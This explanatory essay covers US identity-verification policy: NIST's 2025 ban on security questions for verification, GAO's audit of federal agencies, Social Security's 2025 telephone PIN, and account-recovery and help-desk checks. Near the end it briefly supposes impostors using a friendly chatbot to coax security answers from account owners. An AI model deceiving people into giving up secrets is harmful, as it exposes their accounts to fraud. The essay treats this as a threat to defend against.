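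The 2025 revision is much plainer. Temoshok and colleagues write that knowledge-based checks "SHALL NOT be used for identity verification", though services "MAY employ" them in fraud management. In the volume on signing in, they also forbid services from prompting users to use security questions "when choosing passwords".

These rules bind US federal agencies, except for national security systems, so a bank that still uses security questions doesn't violate them. According to NIST, the White House budget office (OMB) expects agencies' existing systems to comply within a year of a revision and new systems to comply at launch. Existing systems should therefore have met the 2025 revision by about July 2026. An agency can use another method if it documents that the protection is comparable.

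Not all agencies and companies followed the 2017 edition. David Temoshok, the 2025 revision's lead author, told the payments news site PYMNTS that he still saw organisations using knowledge questions for sign-in and identity proofing.

### The agencies that GAO told to stop

GAO's 2019 audit covered six agencies with large public websites. The IRS had dropped credit-file questions from Get Transcript, and the General Services Administration had dropped them from Login.gov, a sign-in service that several agencies share. GAO told the other four to make plans to stop using the questions.

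| Agency | Position in 2019 | What GAO later accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security Administration | Intended to reduce or end their use, with no specific plan | A plan with milestones |
| Postal Service | Intended to reduce or end their use, with no specific plan | A working replacement for its Informed Delivery service |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | Still used them for some people | A plan with milestones |
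| Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services | No plans to stop | A plan with a timetable, in October 2023 |

GAO now lists all four recommendations as implemented. It had asked only for plans, so this status does not show that the three agencies with plans have stopped asking the questions. GAO also lists as implemented its recommendations that NIST give agencies more practical guidance and that OMB make them report their progress.

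The health department, which runs the Medicare and Medicaid agency, objected that the alternatives would burden some people and shut others out. FedScoop's *Benefits agencies, lacking guidance, slow to abandon traditional identity verification* quotes the department's reply that "in-person for rural populations is not viable due to travel distance". GAO answered that a variety of methods existed.

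The department was right that no single replacement suits everyone, but that is a reason to offer several. A code sent by post, for example, reaches remote homes as well as city ones. Temoshok and colleagues now advise services to accept different kinds of evidence and to help people who can't complete the usual process. However, running several methods costs more, and cost was another of the department's concerns.

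### Social Security's telephone checks

Dropping security questions is hard for an agency whose customers rely on the phone, as the Social Security Administration's experience in 2025 showed. Beneficiaries who phoned to change the bank account for their retirement or disability payments had to answer knowledge questions. Leland Dudek, then acting commissioner, said the information behind those questions was "already in the public domain", according to The Independent. He put the agency's losses to direct-deposit fraud at more than $100 million a year.

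The Social Security Administration first planned to require proof of identity online or in person from 31 March 2025. People who couldn't use its website could start a claim by phone but would have to visit an office to finish it. After protests, the agency dropped this plan for new claims. The Social Security Administration (2025) announced that from 14 April people could complete any type of claim by phone. Software would look for suspicious patterns, and staff would ask flagged callers to prove their identity in person.

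For changes of bank details, the Social Security Administration replaced security questions with a Security Authentication PIN. Biometric Update's *Social Security Admin eases phone ID verification rules, but confusion persists* describes the process. The beneficiary opens an online account, which involves uploading a photo of an identity document and taking a selfie. The account then generates an eight-digit number, valid for three hours, which she reads to the agent or enters into the automated phone system.

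An impostor can't get the PIN by chatting with the account holder about her childhood, because the PIN doesn't exist until she asks for it. She could still read a new one to a caller who claims to work for Social Security, so the PIN makes elicitation useless, but pretexting can still sometimes work.

The PIN also excludes many of the people who most need phone service. It comes from an online account, and some people call because they can't use one. The disability coalition CCD (2025) told the agency that the process "essentially ends phone service" for some tasks and puts an unreasonable burden on older adults, widows and orphans, among others.

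In July 2025, the agency proposed extending the PIN to four routine phone services, including changes of address and requests for tax documents. AARP's *SSA Drops Proposed Restrictions on Some Phone Services* reports that the agency estimated this would send more than 3.4 million extra people a year to its offices, or about 13,600 each working day. The agency was then cutting its staff from about 57,000 to 50,000. After AARP, which represents older Americans, objected, the agency said the PIN was optional and, according to Axios' *Trump administration rolls out new Social Security hurdles, then says they're optional* (2025), that it had always intended it to be.

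Biometric Update found that a new regulatory filing allowed knowledge questions as a fallback, but staff instructions still required the PIN to change bank details, with a few narrow exceptions. In March 2026, the Social Security Administration (2026) asked to renew the PIN process and described the knowledge questions as part of its "prior telephone process" for direct deposit. The agency has therefore removed the questions from the phone request that most directly moves money, while allowing them more widely for other requests.

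It is unclear how much fraud this prevented. Between late March and late April 2025, the agency flagged more than 20,000 suspicious calls, and most of the callers never called back. Some were probably criminals, but the count would also include any genuine beneficiaries who gave up. Michael Astrue, a former commissioner, told AARP that phone service had been "essentially fraud-free". Dudek's $100 million figure does not contradict him, because it covers all direct-deposit fraud, not just fraud by phone.

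The Social Security Administration's paperwork filing for the PIN, *mySocial Security* (2025), lists a public burden of about 2.8 million hours for 7.4 million responses, or about 23 minutes each. Not all of this is extra time, because the old calls took time too.

### Four ways to recover an account

Temoshok and colleagues recognise four methods of account recovery: saved codes, issued codes, trusted contacts and repeated identity proofing. A service must support at least one of them. How much the owner has to present depends on how well the account is protected. If a password alone opens the account, one code is enough to recover it. If signing in takes two checks, the owner can recover it in any of three ways. In the notation used earlier, with C₁ and C₂ for codes obtained by different methods, A for a sign-in method that still works and I for repeated identity proofing, the rules are:

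X ⇐ C₁ ∧ C₂

X ⇐ C₁ ∧ A

X ⇐ I

An impostor needs to satisfy only one rule. If a service's identity proofing is poor, he can ignore the codes.

**Saved codes.** The service gives the owner a random code when she opens the account, and she prints it or writes it down. The code must have at least 64 bits of randomness, or more than 10¹⁹ possibilities, so limits on guesses hardly matter. The service stores it in scrambled form and replaces it after one use. NIST describes printed codes as among the cheapest sign-in methods to issue and suggests keeping them in a locked container at home.

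Nobody will give away a 20-digit recovery code while chatting about their school days. A caller posing as the bank could still ask the owner to read it out, and the code would work until she used or replaced it. But she would have to find the paper it is written on, which gives her a moment to wonder why the bank wants it. The method fails people who lose the paper, travel without it, or have nowhere private to keep it. It needs no phone or email, so it could suit some of the school pupils who will lose security questions when Microsoft retires them.

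**Issued codes.** The service sends a code of at least six digits to an address the owner registered and confirmed beforehand. A code sent by text or voice call lasts at most 10 minutes, one sent by email 24 hours, and one sent by post 21 days, or 30 days outside the contiguous United States. The guidelines forbid sending sign-in codes by email, because a password may be an inbox's only protection, but they allow emailed recovery codes for the sake of usability.

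An account owner can read a recovery code to an impostor, and a phone company employee can transfer the owner's number to someone else's device. Texted codes succeeded more often than security questions in both of Google's studies, but they work only if the owner's contact details are current. Services must let people register at least two addresses. A code sent by post helps people who have no phone, provided they have a stable address and can wait.

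An account owner can name friends or relatives in advance as trusted contacts, and the service sends the recovery code to one of them to pass on. This code can last up to 24 hours longer than an ordinary one to allow time for the handoff. Temoshok and colleagues require services to let owners view and change their contacts, and recommend reminding owners every year to review the list.

A trusted contact is another person an impostor can deceive, for example by pretending to be the owner in trouble. Heiding and colleagues found that calls from a supposed relative in distress were among the most persuasive they tested. Calling the owner back on a familiar number would defeat most such attempts, but the guidelines do not require it. The annual review matters because a former partner can remain on the list long after a separation. Trusted contacts also did worse than email or text messages in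 the trial by Lassak and colleagues, and people without anyone they trust cannot use this method.

**Repeated identity proofing.** The owner proves who she is again, and the service checks that she matches the person who opened the account. If the service kept a good copy of her identity document or a biometric sample, it may only need to compare her with that. Temoshok and colleagues' list of acceptable ways to link an applicant to her evidence includes comparing her face with the photograph on a document, having her sign in to an existing account such as a bank account, and having her report the value of a tiny payment sent to that account. Each method tests whether she holds or controls something, whereas a security question tests only what she knows.

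A deceived owner could send an impostor photographs of her passport and her face. FinCEN's reports of suspected deepfakes show that banks already worry about forged documents, and NIST added controls against forged media in the 2025 revision for this reason. Repeating the identity check also works only if the service checked the owner's identity originally, and many shops and webmail companies never do.

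People without documents, or whose documents show an old name, have the most trouble proving their identity. For them, NIST's guidelines provide for trusted referees, who are staff trained to judge unusual cases. The guidelines also let someone who knows the applicant vouch for her circumstances. NIST gives the example of a homeless veteran with no papers. A referee costs more than a web page, and a persuasive impostor could try to deceive one with a false story of hardship, so services have to train referees well.

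None of the three kinds of code is phishing-resistant, so even an account with a passkey becomes easier to phish when its owner has to recover it. The best protection is to avoid needing recovery. Temoshok and colleagues recommend registering at least two separate ways of signing in. Someone who loses her phone can then use a spare security key instead of recovering the account.

### What a help desk can check

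The NIST guidelines barely cover help desks. They allow a service to let people recover accounts through its staff if it analyses the risk and documents the method. Other NIST rules, telephone regulations and company advice suggest how to do this, but there is little published evidence on whether it works.

In a callback, the agent hangs up and calls the number already on file. Since 2007, the FCC has allowed US phone companies to release call records this way. A callback stops an impostor who knows every fact about the account owner but doesn't have her phone. It fails if someone has recently taken over the number, or if the agent agrees to call a "new" number that the caller supplies. For identity proofing, Temoshok and colleagues recommend checking whether the number has been moved to a new device and how long the phone account has existed. TransUnion, which sells such checks, gives similar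 advice. Callbacks don't help owners who have lost their phones, which is a common reason for calling a help desk.

An agent can verify the account owner by sending an approval request to a phone or laptop she registered earlier. A simple "approve" button is a poor check because people press it to make the messages stop. Temoshok and colleagues no longer accept it for sign-in, even if the user must first compare two numbers. They also reject having the user pick the right number from a short list, since someone guessing among three numbers would be right a third of the time. They require the user to transfer a code from one screen to the other by typing or scanning it.

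A help desk could apply the same rule. Requiring account owners to type a code keeps them from approving a request absent-mindedly, but it doesn't protect an owner whom an impostor is guiding through the steps. The credit union InTouch and its supplier reported the speed and uptake of device checks, but not how many impostors the checks stopped.

**Confirmation by a manager.** A company can ask an employee's manager to confirm a reset. This is stronger than asking the caller for the manager's name, as Clorox's back-up procedure allegedly did, because it involves a second person. It only works if the agent takes the manager's contact details from the company's own directory and the manager speaks to the employee before approving the reset. A busy manager might otherwise reply "yes" without checking.

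In 2017, NIST required a trusted referee to pass identity proofing at the same level as the applicant. By the same reasoning, a manager who approves an employee's reset should use an account with sign-in protection at least as strong as the employee's. Manager approval is slow at night and awkward for contractors, who may have no manager in the directory. It does not suit a bank's customers, for whom the nearest equivalent is a trusted contact.

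Delaying account recovery gives the real owner time to object, if she is notified. Temoshok and colleagues require services to send a notice after every account recovery and to support at least two notification addresses, so that an impostor who controls her phone may not be able to hide the message. Honan's attackers did their damage within about half an hour, so a notice that arrives after the reset can come too late. Delaying the most damaging actions, such as large payments, for a day would give the owner time to respond.

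Organisations are under pressure to remove delays. Social Security used to hold online changes of bank details for 30 days, but when it tightened its identity checks in 2025, it planned to process them in one business day, according to The Independent. The faster process helps people who have closed their old bank account and need the money quickly, but it removes a safeguard that worked even when an impostor had passed the identity check. Help desks tend to reset accounts at once because an employee who is locked out until the next day costs her employer a day's pay.

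These checks work only if staff carry them out, which Clorox says its contractor's agents failed to do. A company could make the checks harder to skip by configuring the reset tool to issue a password only after they are complete, and by requiring a second person to approve exceptions. For identity proofing, Temoshok and colleagues also require training in spotting fraud and controls against staff who collude with criminals. Both would make sense for a help desk too.

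### Knowledge questions as one signal among several

Organisations that keep knowledge questions often argue that a weak check is better than none, as long as it is not the only one. Whether the questions help depends on how much more often owners answer correctly than impostors do. Let

r = share of owners who answer correctly ÷ share of impostors who answer correctly

A correct answer multiplies the odds that a caller is genuine by r. It doesn't change the odds if r is 1, and it makes the caller more suspect if r is below 1. The table applies this to rates from Google and Pindrop, assuming that 1 caller in 100 is an impostor, which gives starting odds of 99 to 1.

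| Setting | Owners correct | Impostors correct | r | Odds of a genuine caller after a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, signing in from a familiar device, 2018 | 78% | 22% | 3.5 | about 350 to 1 |
| Google, recovering an account, 2018 | 38% | 22% | 1.7 | about 170 to 1 |
| Pindrop's worst contact centre | 46% | 92% | 0.5 | about 50 to 1 |

The second row is a rough comparison, because the 22% comes from phishers trying to sign in, and Google did not measure impostors in its recovery sample. Even so, the questions seem least informative during account recovery, where organisations have used them most.

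Elicitation would lower r further. Suppose that a friendly chatbot obtained the answer from 30% (the same illustrative figure as before) of the owners whose answers the phishers got wrong. The impostors' success rate in the first row would rise from 22% to about 45%, and r would fall from 3.5 to 1.7. The question would lose about half its value even if Google used it in the same way.

There is still a case for keeping security questions. They cost little, work over any phone, and may be all an agent has when a caller has no other registered method. At the better end of the table, a wrong answer is also useful. In the first row, it would cut the odds that the caller is genuine from 99 to 1 to about 28 to 1. That justifies another check but not a refusal, since most people who answer incorrectly are still genuine.

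The case against keeping knowledge questions as a supplementary check is that a supplementary check easily becomes the only one. In Social Security's July 2025 filing, knowledge questions were the fallback for callers without a PIN, and impostors can choose the fallback too. A bank that routinely asks customers about their first pet also teaches them to expect such questions, which makes a call from someone impersonating the bank more convincing.

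The stronger case is for removing security questions wherever an answer can open an account. The 2025 NIST rule is a reasonable model for any remaining use, in which a wrong answer can prompt further checks but a right answer never gets anyone in by itself. Credit-file questions fit that role better than stored ones because the organisation does not have to collect or keep the answers. Removal is fair only if people who relied on the questions have another way in, such as a code sent by post, a printed code or an appointment with trained staff. Once a company provides such alternatives, it can stop asking new customers for a first school or pet and delete the answers it already holds, so that a future data breach does not expose them.
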